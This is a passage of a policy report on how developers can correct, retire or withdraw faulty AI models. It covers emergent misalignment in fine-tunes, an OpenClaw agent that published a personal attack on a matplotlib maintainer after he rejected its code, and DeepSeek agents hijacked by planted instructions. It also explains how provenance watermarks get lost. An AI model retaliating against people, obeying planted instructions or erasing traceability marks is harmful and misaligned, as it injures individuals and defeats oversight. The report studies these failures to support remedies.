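A year later, the developer discovers that version 1 sometimes deceives people, and trains a corrected version 2 with weights *B′*. The insurer's model still runs on *B* + *D*, because publishing *B′* changes neither *B* nor *D*, and the insurer's software keeps sending requests to the ID of its old fine-tune. Rolling back or replacing version 1 for everyone who used it directly would not change the insurer's letters either.

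The insurer can't safely add *D* to *B′*, because training calculated *D* for the weights in *B*. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a partial exception. This form of fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes as a small add-on. If the two versions have the same internal structure, someone can attach the old add-on to the new model. But only testing can show whether the combination still writes good letters and whether the old changes bring back some of the deception.

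To fix the fault reliably, the insurer has to start again. It has to find its original examples, train version 2 on them, test the new model for both letter quality and the fault, and then switch its software to the new model. Each step costs money, and some may be impossible if the insurer has deleted the examples or the only employee who understood the project has left.

Emergent misalignment is even harder to correct by changing the base model, because the base model had no fault. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to Betley's questions, so the whole problem lies in *D*. Retraining a newer base model on the same bad examples could recreate it. An owner who moved the insecure-code data from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would have seen the misalignment rate rise from about 20% to about 50%. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* also reports that training on insecure code lowered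 alignment in Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, which are much newer than the Qwen model Betley's team used. The owner has to correct the data as well as change the model.

Correcting a fault takes more work when the weights are open. Casper and colleagues observe that people in several countries often modify and redistribute these models many times over. One person may fine-tune Qwen for medicine, another may merge the result with a different model, and a clinic may then fine-tune the merged version on its own records. If Alibaba corrects Qwen, the clinic gets the correction only if the other two repeat their work on the new base, or if the clinic abandons their versions and starts from Alibaba's.

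### Retirement as forced migration

A developer can retire a hosted model to move every customer off it, including those who ignore warnings. OpenAI's fine-tunes stop working when their base model is retired, so retirement ends all flawed fine-tunes without anyone having to identify them, but it also ends the sound ones.

Developers give notice before withdrawing a model so that customers can prepare. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons.

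OpenAI gave notice on 14 October 2026 that it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. That is 92 days' notice, about half of the six-month minimum it generally promises. OpenAI's schedule includes no reason for the difference. GPT-5.1 gets the full period of 182 days.

If retirement were the only remedy, a flawed fine-tune of GPT-4o could keep answering requests for 92 days after OpenAI decided to act, and a model on the normal timetable could do so for about six months. Both figures assume that OpenAI announces the retirement on the day it learns of the fault. A fine-tune made in February 2025, when Betley's team first described the problem, could run for almost two years before the January 2027 shutdown.

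Some copies may last longer. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Microsoft's *model retirements* says that fine-tuned models on its cloud follow a different schedule from their base models. Microsoft's end date for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is 31 March 2027, so a fine-tune there could remain available 76 days longer than its equivalent at OpenAI.

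If OpenAI knows which fine-tune is at fault, it can disable that one immediately. Retirement matters for the faulty fine-tunes that nobody has identified. A shorter notice period would limit the harm they do, but it would also give every other customer less time to retrain and test a replacement, and hurried fine-tuning can easily introduce new faults.

Many customers with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will not get to fine-tune a replacement. New training jobs end 84 days after the notice, and after that these customers will have to use a standard model, for which OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, with careful instructions. The switch is a nuisance for a company that has invested in its own version, but it would eliminate emergent misalignment because the customer's bad examples would no longer affect the weights.

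Alibaba can't set such a date for Qwen weights that people have already downloaded. It can stop supporting Qwen2.5-Coder and recommend a newer model, but the owner of a misaligned fine-tune can keep running it indefinitely.

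## The MJ Rathbun agent: when nobody knows which model is running

OpenAI can switch off a customer's misaligned fine-tune once somebody has traced the misbehaviour to it. In February 2026, an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, published an attack on a volunteer programmer. The agent's operator came forward anonymously after six days and described how they had set it up, but did not name any of the models. The programmer has not said which company's model wrote the attack either.

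### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. On 10 February, a contributor called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to its code on GitHub, where programmers work on such projects together. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), a timeline compiled that week, records that the change was meant to make one operation 36% faster. MJ Rathbun was an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a computer's programs and online accounts.

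Shambaugh turned the change down. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, and that he had written up this task as practice for beginners. The maintainers later decided the change wasn't worth making anyway.

Within about 40 minutes, the agent had published a roughly 1,100-word blog post about Shambaugh. It had looked up his earlier contributions, and it accused him of gatekeeping and attributed the refusal to insecurity. It apologised later that day, but Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

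With a reader's help, Shambaugh then plotted the agent's GitHub activity. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but a person could still have sent it a message at the right moment.

### What the operator disclosed

The operator described the project in a post on the agent's blog, and Shambaugh reproduces much of it. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, and switched between several models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it was doing.

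OpenClaw makes this easy. It works with any language model, keeps its data on the user's machine and has no central server between the user and the agent, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). Longterm Wiki lists OpenClaw's default model as Claude Opus 4.5, but that is weak evidence of which model the agent was running, because its operator kept changing models. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog guessed "Qwen K2 Instruct", which combines the names of models from two Chinese companies.

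The operator gave the agent brief instructions to find bugs in scientific projects, submit fixes and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to reply without consulting them. The operator says that they did not order the attack or read it before it was posted, and that they responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

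The agent's personality came from SOUL.md, a plain-English file that an OpenClaw agent reads when it starts and is allowed to rewrite. Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech, not stand down when it was right, and not be an asshole. The operator did not know when some of these lines, including the one about not standing down, were added. The agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have rewritten the file under that influence.

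No AI company is known to have intervened. The agent kept submitting code and blogging for about six days after the attack, until the operator came forward and Shambaugh asked them to shut it down. The account then became inactive, presumably because the operator agreed. The operator has not explained why they let it run so long.

Much of this depends on the operator telling the truth. Whoever wrote the post could publish on the agent's blog, so they almost certainly controlled the agent. But they may have invented the SOUL.md file, and they released no record of their messages to the agent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted doubts about how autonomous the agent was, since anyone can easily prompt a bot to behave like this while staying in full control.

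Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Much of the evidence counts only against the last possibility. The agent produced long posts one after another, faster than a person could research and write them, in a style unlike the operator's misspelled prose. But a model would have written just as fast on the operator's orders. The case that the agent acted on its own rather than on orders depends more on the operator's account and on the agent's behaviour afterwards, when it apologised and attacked nobody else.

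### From a complaint to an account

The model's developer could have responded only if it had a report of the incident, proof that its model was involved, a way to trace the incident to the customer's account, and control over that account.

The story reached the top of the forum Hacker News, so AI companies almost certainly saw it. But Shambaugh had no model name or request number to give them, and he did not know which company to complain to. He appealed publicly to the operator instead. A publisher of an open-weight model that read the story would have had no more reason than anyone else to think its model was responsible.

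The developer of a hosted model could have checked its logs for proof that its model wrote Rathbun's post. The post was long, distinctive and published at a known time, so searching recent responses for one of its sentences should have found the session that produced it. Switching providers limits how much of an agent's work each company sees, but the company whose model writes a post still sees that post. A company that keeps logs for 30 days, as OpenAI does by default, would still have had the evidence when the operator came forward.

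*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need the agent's output. An authorised party plants a distinctive signal, called a canary, in material that the agent will read, then asks the model's vendor to search for the signal in a narrow time window of its logs. An exact phrase is enough if the operator isn't trying to evade detection, and the paper reports that its protocol also withstands attempts to transform the signal. Shambaugh's comment refusing the code was an unintentional canary, because few other sessions can have contained it in the 40 minutes before the attack appeared.

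This search could still fail. If the operator used the model through a cloud host such as Amazon's Bedrock, the host would have to search. A company may also refuse to search its customers' conversations in response to a stranger's complaint, and it should be careful about whose requests it accepts, since the same search could unmask an anonymous critic. If the operator downloaded the weights, the only logs are on the operator's machine. Tse and colleagues list this among the risks of open release, because developers can't trace a particular misuse to its source.

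A developer that found the session in a hosted model's logs could usually identify the account too. If the operator had bought access through a reseller, the account would be the reseller's, and the developer would need the reseller's help to find the customer. If the operator was running a downloaded copy, there would be no account to identify.

The developer could then have suspended the account, as OpenAI did with FoloToy, but Rathbun's operator already used other providers and could have switched to one of their models. GitHub had more power over the agent than any model developer did, because it hosted both the agent's account and its blog and could have closed them without knowing which model was running. The agent might still have returned, since it had suggested resubmitting the code from a different account. Shambaugh wants platforms to be required to enforce rules that make agents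 identifiable and traceable to their owners.

### Marks in text and in weights

Without logs, an investigator has to identify the model from its output or its weights. A watermark in the output is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In one well-known design, the software that runs the model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and makes green tokens slightly more likely. Someone with the key can count the green tokens *G* in a text of *T* tokens and calculate

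*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) ÷ √(*T*/4),

which measures how far the count is from the half expected by chance. If Rathbun's post had 1,400 tokens and 60% of them were green, *z* would be about 7.5, far too high for a coincidence.

Such a mark survives copying and light editing, though heavy rewriting weakens it. The mark comes from the software that picks the tokens, not from the weights, so someone running downloaded weights can turn it off, while a hosted model's customer can't because that software runs on the developer's server. Developers can instead train a model so that its weights produce the watermark, but Casper and colleagues report that common modifications can make these marks undetectable. These modifications include fine-tuning, merging, pruning (removing some of the weights) and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware). People do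 all of these for ordinary reasons, so a mark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

A fingerprint identifies the model itself. The developer can train the model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, and an investigator can check for it by sending that prompt in conversation. The developer can also add a faint pattern of noise across the weights, but an investigator needs a copy of the weights to find it. Some of these weight patterns are hard to remove, but combining several modifications can still remove them. The pattern may also be lost through distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's outputs, because the new model has different weights.

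Researchers can infer a derivative's parent without any mark by comparing the weights of two models and testing statistically whether they were trained independently. A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights, so the connection is usually detectable. Testing one pair takes little compute, but mapping a whole model-sharing site such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Casper and colleagues add that existing methods do not handle merged models, largely neglect distilled ones, and would need to be more robust against people who deliberately hide a model's origins.

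Comparing weights would have helped in the Rathbun case only if the operator had been running a local model and had shared its weights. The comparison could then have shown that an unfamiliar derivative came from, say, Qwen, and Alibaba could have tested whether the fault was in its own model or fine-tuning had introduced it.

Anyone could have talked to the agent, however, because it answered comments on GitHub. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a "detective agent" that asks another agent questions and uses the conversation to identify which of a known set of models the other agent runs on. The method needs roughly 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and instructions. It also identifies only the model answering its questions, which in Rathbun's case may not have been the one that wrote the attack.

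Some people seem to have run a crude version of this test by accident. Commenters on Shambaugh's blog reported that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string that makes Claude refuse to continue. Rathbun kept working. It may never have read the string, or it may have been using another company's model at the time.

Few developers of open-weight models describe preparing for this kind of investigation. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of provenance methods, though some developers may use them without reporting it.

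### The operator's failing or the model's

Many readers blamed the operator. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog compared the operator to somebody who leaves a gun where a monkey can find it. If these readers are right, the developer has no fault to correct and should at most suspend a careless customer.

The operator was careless by their own account. They gave the agent a combative personality, told it not to check with them, and left it running after it attacked someone. But carelessness doesn't show that they intended the attack, so it could still have been a misalignment incident. Shambaugh also points out how tame the SOUL.md file is. It contains none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. If a few boastful lines are enough to produce a personal attack, other operators will write similar ones without expecting any harm, and suspending one operator won't prevent attacks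 by the others' agents.

If the operator ordered the attack, it was misuse. Shambaugh argues that either way the model wrote it, whereas ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their websites. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because agents usually reach a model through the API, with the operator's own instructions, and somebody may have asked this one only for a spirited reply to discrimination.

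The agent's records would distinguish these possibilities better than its published posts. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis* (2026) finds that investigators can often use OpenClaw's session logs to trace an action from the command back through the model's reasoning to the user's request. They can then classify the action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. If the operator's account is true, the attack probably derived from an ambiguous instruction, since the operator had told the agent to respond however it wanted. Earlier versions of SOUL.md would show who wrote the line about not standing down.

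Even complete logs could leave the cause uncertain, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Researchers would have to replay the refusal many times with several models, using both Rathbun's SOUL.md and OpenClaw's default file. If most models attacked Shambaugh under Rathbun's file and none did under the default, the file would be the main cause. If one model attacked him under both, its developer would have a fault to fix. If only one model attacked him, and only under Rathbun's file, the operator would share the blame, but the developer could still train the model to handle such a file better.

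Open weights would make this experiment easier, because anyone with a copy can rerun the exact version indefinitely, while a hosted model may be retired. But the researchers would need to know which models to include, and the operator hasn't told anyone so far.

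## WizardLM-2 and Gemma: withdrawing published weights

A developer that withdraws an open-weight model can remove only the copies it controls. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within hours of publishing it in April 2024, but people could still download the model in 2026. In late 2025, Google removed its Gemma models from one of its websites but left the weights available elsewhere.

Neither case is a clear misalignment incident. Microsoft had skipped a test and reported no fault in the model. Gemma had made up facts, which is usually a mistake rather than the pursuit of an unintended aim. But a developer that withdrew a model for deceiving its users would face the same practical obstacles.

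### A release that lasted a few hours

A group of Microsoft researchers in Beijing announced their WizardLM-2 models in three sizes, with 7 billion, 70 billion and 141 billion weights. The largest was a fine-tune of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the researchers rated it the best open model in their own tests of complex tasks. They put the smallest and largest on Hugging Face and promised the middle one within days.

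The weights were taken down a few hours later. The team's Hugging Face account, WizardLM, said the team had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which was required for all new models, and promised to re-release the model as soon as possible. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), quoting The Information, adds that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication. The board tested whether a model could carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content.

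This was a very strict rule, because it blocked a release without requiring any evidence of a fault. But evidently nothing prevented the researchers from uploading the weights without the board's approval.

The team also hid its older models and its datasets, which people had been downloading more than 100,000 times a month, according to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded WizardLM-2 and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment.

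### The test that OctoAI ran

OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for paying customers, had started serving WizardLM-2 just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept serving the model under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and arranged a toxicity test with Vijil, a company that sells AI testing.

Vijil sent the model 9,900 prompts in nine categories, including insults, threats and sexually explicit material. Some prompts came from a public benchmark, others from a model built to provoke bad answers, and the rest from human experts. A separate model that detects toxic text marked each reply as a pass or a fail. Vijil ran the same test on the original Mixtral 8x22B and on Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a smaller model that Mistral had trained to follow instructions.

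Based on the pass rates OctoAI published, WizardLM-2 failed 112 prompts (1.1%), the original Mixtral 8x22B failed 949 (9.6%), and the smaller Mixtral failed 136 (1.4%). WizardLM-2 and the smaller Mixtral therefore did about equally well. OctoAI lists their overall scores as 98.33 and 92.93, but the second figure appears to be an error, because each overall score is meant to be the average of the nine pass rates and the smaller model's average is about 98.5.

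OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, because it was selling access to the model and promoting Vijil's service in the same post. The test also covered much less than its size suggests. All three models passed every one of the 2,850 prompts in the largest category, so those prompts showed no difference between them. Only 50 prompts were adversarial attacks, of which WizardLM-2 failed two and the other models failed none. A test for toxic language also can't replace the board's tests for harmful tasks, and it doesn't measure whether a model deceives people.

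The test gives fairly good evidence that Microsoft's fine-tuning made Mixtral less toxic. Anyone who wanted toxic text could get it more easily from the original Mixtral, which was still available, so withdrawing WizardLM-2 probably did little to limit this harm.

### What was still available in 2026

Microsoft does not appear to have published its own test result or re-released the model. When the team announced a paper in July 2024, it mentioned WizardLM-2's training data but did not mention re-releasing the model. Ten older models reappeared under a new account, shown on Hugging Face's *WizardLM Team* page, but WizardLM-2 did not. In mid-2026 the team's original account, Hugging Face's *WizardLM*, had no public models.

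Other people's copies have lasted much longer than the official ones. A user called alpindale re-uploaded the largest model, and Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page showed 9,808 downloads of that copy in one month, two years after the withdrawal. Ollama, which distributes models for people to run on their own computers, offers compressed versions of the smallest and largest models. Its counter showed 364,600 downloads about a year after the withdrawal and later reached 615,400.

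Customers could also still pay to use WizardLM-2 on other companies' servers. In October 2026, OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, offered it at $0.62 per million tokens on its *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page. No provider on OpenRouter has served it since 18 November 2026, 31 months after Microsoft withdrew it. The providers' reasons are unknown, but by then the model was very old and customers had much better options. Another host, Featherless, also listed the re-upload (*WizardLM-2 8x22B*, 2024) and a derivative of the smallest WizardLM-2 model that someone had altered to refuse fewer requests (*WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated*, 2024).

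Microsoft kept control of only the 70-billion-parameter model, which the researchers had not yet uploaded when they withdrew the others. It never came out, though Ollama's description still lists it as "coming soon".

### Google takes Gemma off AI Studio

At a US Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had falsely reported a child rape accusation against the activist Robby Starbuck. The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma, when asked whether the senator had been accused of rape, had invented an accusation, given the wrong year for the campaign it described, and supplied links to articles that did not exist. She asked Google to remove the false material from Gemma and shut the model down until the company could control it.

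On 31 October, Google announced that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. According to VentureBeat, Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, which was never its intended use. Google kept offering Gemma through its API, and developers could still get the weights.

In a second letter, quoted in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, which the removal would not affect. She was right about this. She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, but that figure probably counts downloads, since one person can download a model many times. The following April, Google's *Gemma 4* announcement reported over 400 million downloads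 and more than 100,000 variants.

The letter also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, so Google evidently knew how to prevent such answers. That is a good argument for improving the next Gemma, but it doesn't give Google a way to repair the existing copies.

Removing Gemma from AI Studio did serve Google's narrower stated purpose. Anyone who wanted to ask Gemma about a politician would have had to use the API, download the model or find another company's service. But the measure lasted about five months at most. By 2 April 2026, AI Studio was offering the new Gemma 4 (9to5Google, 2026).

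Google's API later stopped serving Gemma 3, apparently for reasons unrelated to the complaint. In a forum thread from around May 2026, *Gemma 3 API not working*, developers reported that requests to Gemma 3 were failing while Gemma 4 still worked. This would not have affected anyone running a downloaded copy of Gemma 3.

### What a hosting site can delete

Hugging Face stores each model in a repository, a folder that belongs to a user's account. The owner can delete the repository or make it private, as the WizardLM team did. Hugging Face can also remove repositories that other people have uploaded, but it is not known to have removed any copies of WizardLM-2.

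To remove all the copies, Hugging Face would first have to find them. Searching for the model's name would miss a copy uploaded as "wiz_lm_2" (Hugging Face, 2024). The site could instead compare hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so renaming a copy would not hide it.

Converting a weight file changes its hash, so hash matching would miss the converted copy. For example, *WizardLM-2-8x22B-4bit* on Hugging Face contains a quantised copy that behaves much like the original but has a different hash. To identify such copies, Hugging Face would have to compare the weights statistically.

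Hugging Face also can't delete anything from GitHub, Ollama or somebody's hard disk. Ten days after the withdrawal, a programmer known as ethanc8 (2024) listed copies of the team's older models in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* and asked anyone who had saved others to upload them. Even if Hugging Face had deleted every copy it could find, anyone with a saved copy could have uploaded the model again the same day.

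The same list includes a warning that its compiler had not checked whether the copies matched the originals. A drawback of withdrawing the official files is that people who still want the model have to get it from strangers, and most can't easily tell whether someone has tampered with it.

### Whether a developer can revoke the licence

Microsoft's researchers released both WizardLM-2 models under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. It grants everyone who receives the work a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to use it, change it and pass it on. Microsoft can stop distributing WizardLM-2 and put stricter terms on later models, but people who already have WizardLM-2 keep their rights, and anyone who gets a copy from them receives the same rights. A user who sues over patents in the work can lose the patent rights the licence granted, but the licence doesn't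 allow Microsoft to end anyone's rights because the model has a fault.

Microsoft could have argued that the licence was never valid because the researchers published the models without the safety board's approval. That argument would have been hard to win with against people who downloaded the weights from Microsoft's official account and knew nothing of its internal rules. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all. If it doesn't, a developer can't use copyright to make a site remove them, regardless of the licence.

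Google had kept more legal power over its model. In the March 2025 version of the *Gemma Terms of Use*, it reserved the right to restrict use of Gemma "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believed that the use violated the agreement. This right applies to users who break the rules, so Google could not use it to recall a copy of Gemma that invents accusations from a developer who follows them. Google also cannot remotely disable a downloaded copy. To enforce the clause against someone running Gemma on their own computer, it would have to find that person and perhaps go to court.

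The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* reports that Gemma 4 was the first Gemma released under the Apache 2.0 licence. Developers get more certainty because Google can't change the terms later, but Google has less legal power over a faulty Gemma 4 than it had over the version that Blackburn complained about. A government order might override the licence, but it would not make hidden copies easier to find.

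### What withdrawal still achieves

Withdrawing a model most quickly affects software that depends on the official copy. Many programs fetch a model from Hugging Face by repository name, and the download fails once the owner makes the repository private. When the WizardLM team hid its models, Hugging Face warned that some demonstrations would stop working. A company that had saved the weights on its own server would have been unaffected. Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio also created uncertainty for developers, because the company did not tell VentureBeat whether their existing Gemma projects there had been saved.

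This disruption affects harmless applications as well as dangerous ones, just as retiring a hosted model does. The WizardLM team's older models also became unavailable, although the team's explanation covered only the new release.

Withdrawal probably also reduces casual downloads, but WizardLM-2 may have been an exception. OctoAI describes a surge of interest from Reddit users who assumed the missing model was toxic, and judging by Ollama's download counter, many ordinary users seem to have found it anyway. Nobody can tell how many would have downloaded it if Microsoft had left it up.

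Careful deployers may treat a withdrawal as a warning and test the model or choose another, but only if they hear about it. Many copies of WizardLM-2 carry Microsoft's praise for the model without mentioning the missed test. Ollama calls it a state-of-the-art model from Microsoft AI, and alpindale's page repeats the researchers' favourable benchmark results. LM Studio's *Community Model> WizardLM-2-7B by Microsoft*, which offers a converted copy of the smallest model, disclaims responsibility for it and leaves the risk with the user. A developer that withdrew a model because it deceived people would also need to tell those who already had copies what was wrong with it.

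## DeepSeek: relying on advisories and later versions

Once other people have copies of a model, its developer can deal with a fault mainly by publishing an advisory or releasing a successor without the fault. An advisory names the fault, the affected versions and what deployers should do. Both methods work only if deployers choose to act. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published several generations of open-weight models, from R1 in January 2025 to V4 Pro in 2026, and outsiders reported serious faults in the early ones. The later models are much more capable, but it is unclear whether they still have those faults.

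### Agents that obey a stranger

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published test results for three DeepSeek models: the original R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

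The most worrying results concerned agent hijacking. An attacker can plant instructions in an email or web page, such as an order to send out the user's passwords, and hijack an agent that reads and follows them. CAISI tests for this by giving an agent a legitimate task and hiding malicious instructions in the data it has to read. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

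A ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives absolute rates for one set of tests, in which V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model produced them in none. American models can be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest where more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. A company that replaced DeepSeek's model with an American one would have reduced its risk but not eliminated it.

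CAISI also found that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. However, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 agreed with such claims in only 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones in one dataset, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

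### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, found that R1 was more likely to write vulnerable code when a request included certain irrelevant details about who the code was for. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without such details, and 27.2% of the time when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

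The researchers used 50 coding tasks and 121 combinations of details, and sent each prompt five times. A second language model scored the answers from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). This second model was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code when compared with a person's scores for 85 of the same answers.

Each combination therefore produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 in the baseline. With 121 combinations, a gap that large could appear somewhere by chance. Stronger evidence comes from the pattern among the words that made the code significantly worse, which included Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), all of which the Chinese government treats as sensitive.

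The results were more dramatic when CrowdStrike gave R1 a larger task, building a website for a Uyghur group. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see the users' data. Severe flaws appeared every time the researchers repeated the experiment. A site for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

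R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's servers can't have caused the refusals.

### Which of these faults are misalignment

Agent hijacking is mainly a security problem, because an attacker plants instructions that make the agent do something neither its developer nor its user wanted. Jailbreaking is misuse, because the person typing the request intends the harm.

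DeepSeek may well have intended the political slant, since Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". A model that follows its developer's wishes on politics isn't misaligned in the sense used here, even if its users dislike the result.

The insecure code is the best candidate for misalignment, because no user asked for it and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to produce it. CrowdStrike tentatively explains it as emergent misalignment. Training R1 to follow the Chinese government's line may have unintentionally taught it to associate certain groups with negative characteristics, and this may have made its code for them less secure. The effect would run in the opposite direction from the one in the experiment by Betley's team, in which training on insecure code led to hostile opinions. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it doesn't have enough information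 to establish the cause.

The cause matters less to a deployer than the remedy. A bank that uses R1 to write code wants to know whether its copy has the fault and what to do about it. Software companies have a well-developed way of answering both questions, which is to publish advisories.

### How an advisory fixes software

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record what they do. In December 2021, its maintainers disclosed that an attacker could take over a program by getting it to log a specially written line of text. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2021-44228 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so people could refer to it unambiguously. Their advisory listed the affected versions, from an early test release of 2.0 up to 2.14.1, and directed users to version 2.15.0.

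Many companies did not know they had Log4j, because it came inside products they had bought. Security firms released scanners that searched a company's machines for the library's files, including copies packed inside other programs. Once a company found a vulnerable copy, it installed the new version or asked the product's maker to do so. The first fix was incomplete, so the maintainers issued another identifier and another version, and companies had to repeat the process.

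Governments can also set deadlines for installing updates. In October 2025, after hackers broke into the development systems of F5, a maker of networking equipment, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian agencies to list their F5 products and install the company's updates within a week. They had another week to report which devices were affected, according to CBS News' *Cybersecurity order warns of "imminent risk" to federal agencies following possible breach*. CISA knew that federal networks contained thousands of F5 devices, but it expected to need the agencies' reports to learn how exposed they were.

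### What is missing for weights

CrowdStrike's post partly serves as an advisory because it names a model, describes the conditions that trigger the fault, and advises companies to test coding assistants in the setting where they will use them. It doesn't mention a reply from DeepSeek or a notice from the company to people running R1, though DeepSeek may have published one separately.

The finding also has something like an identifier in OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an AI incident database entry based on early news reports of CrowdStrike's work. But the database tracks harms reported in the news, and a company can't use an entry in a scanner to find which of its products contain R1.

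Listing the affected versions is harder for models than for software, because no developer can identify all the derivatives other people have made. CrowdStrike tested a 70-billion-parameter derivative of R1, made by training an existing smaller model on R1's answers. It had the same biases as R1, often in a more extreme form. An advisory that named only the official R1 would not have covered this derivative.

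A better advisory would include a test. DeepSeek or CrowdStrike could publish the coding tasks and trigger words, and each deployer could run them on its own copy, whichever model it was derived from. Running fifty tasks with and without one trigger, five times each, would take only 500 prompts. A deployer could repeat the test after changing models to check whether the fault was gone. However, a developer that trained a successor on the published prompts could make it pass the test without removing the underlying fault.

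Software companies can usually repair a flaw by changing a small part of a program. Developers have no comparably precise way to edit a model's weights, so they normally train a successor, which may answer many unrelated questions differently. Deployers then have to check that the new model still does everything they relied on the old one for. Fine-tunes of the old model don't receive the fix unless their owners train them again.

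An advisory can still help before a later version exists. The simplest precaution against the fault CrowdStrike found would be to leave the customer's identity out of the model's instructions. A deployer could also run all generated code through an ordinary security checker, which would catch some flaws whatever their cause. DoorDash, the American food-delivery company, takes a similar approach with Chinese models. It treats their outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on several overlapping safeguards, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026).

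Finding the affected copies remains the biggest gap. As with WizardLM-2, comparing hashes would miss compressed or fine-tuned copies of R1. A company also may not know which base model a product it bought uses. In March 2026, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anysphere disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model. Before that disclosure, a Cursor customer who read an advisory about Kimi would have had no reason to think it applied to them.

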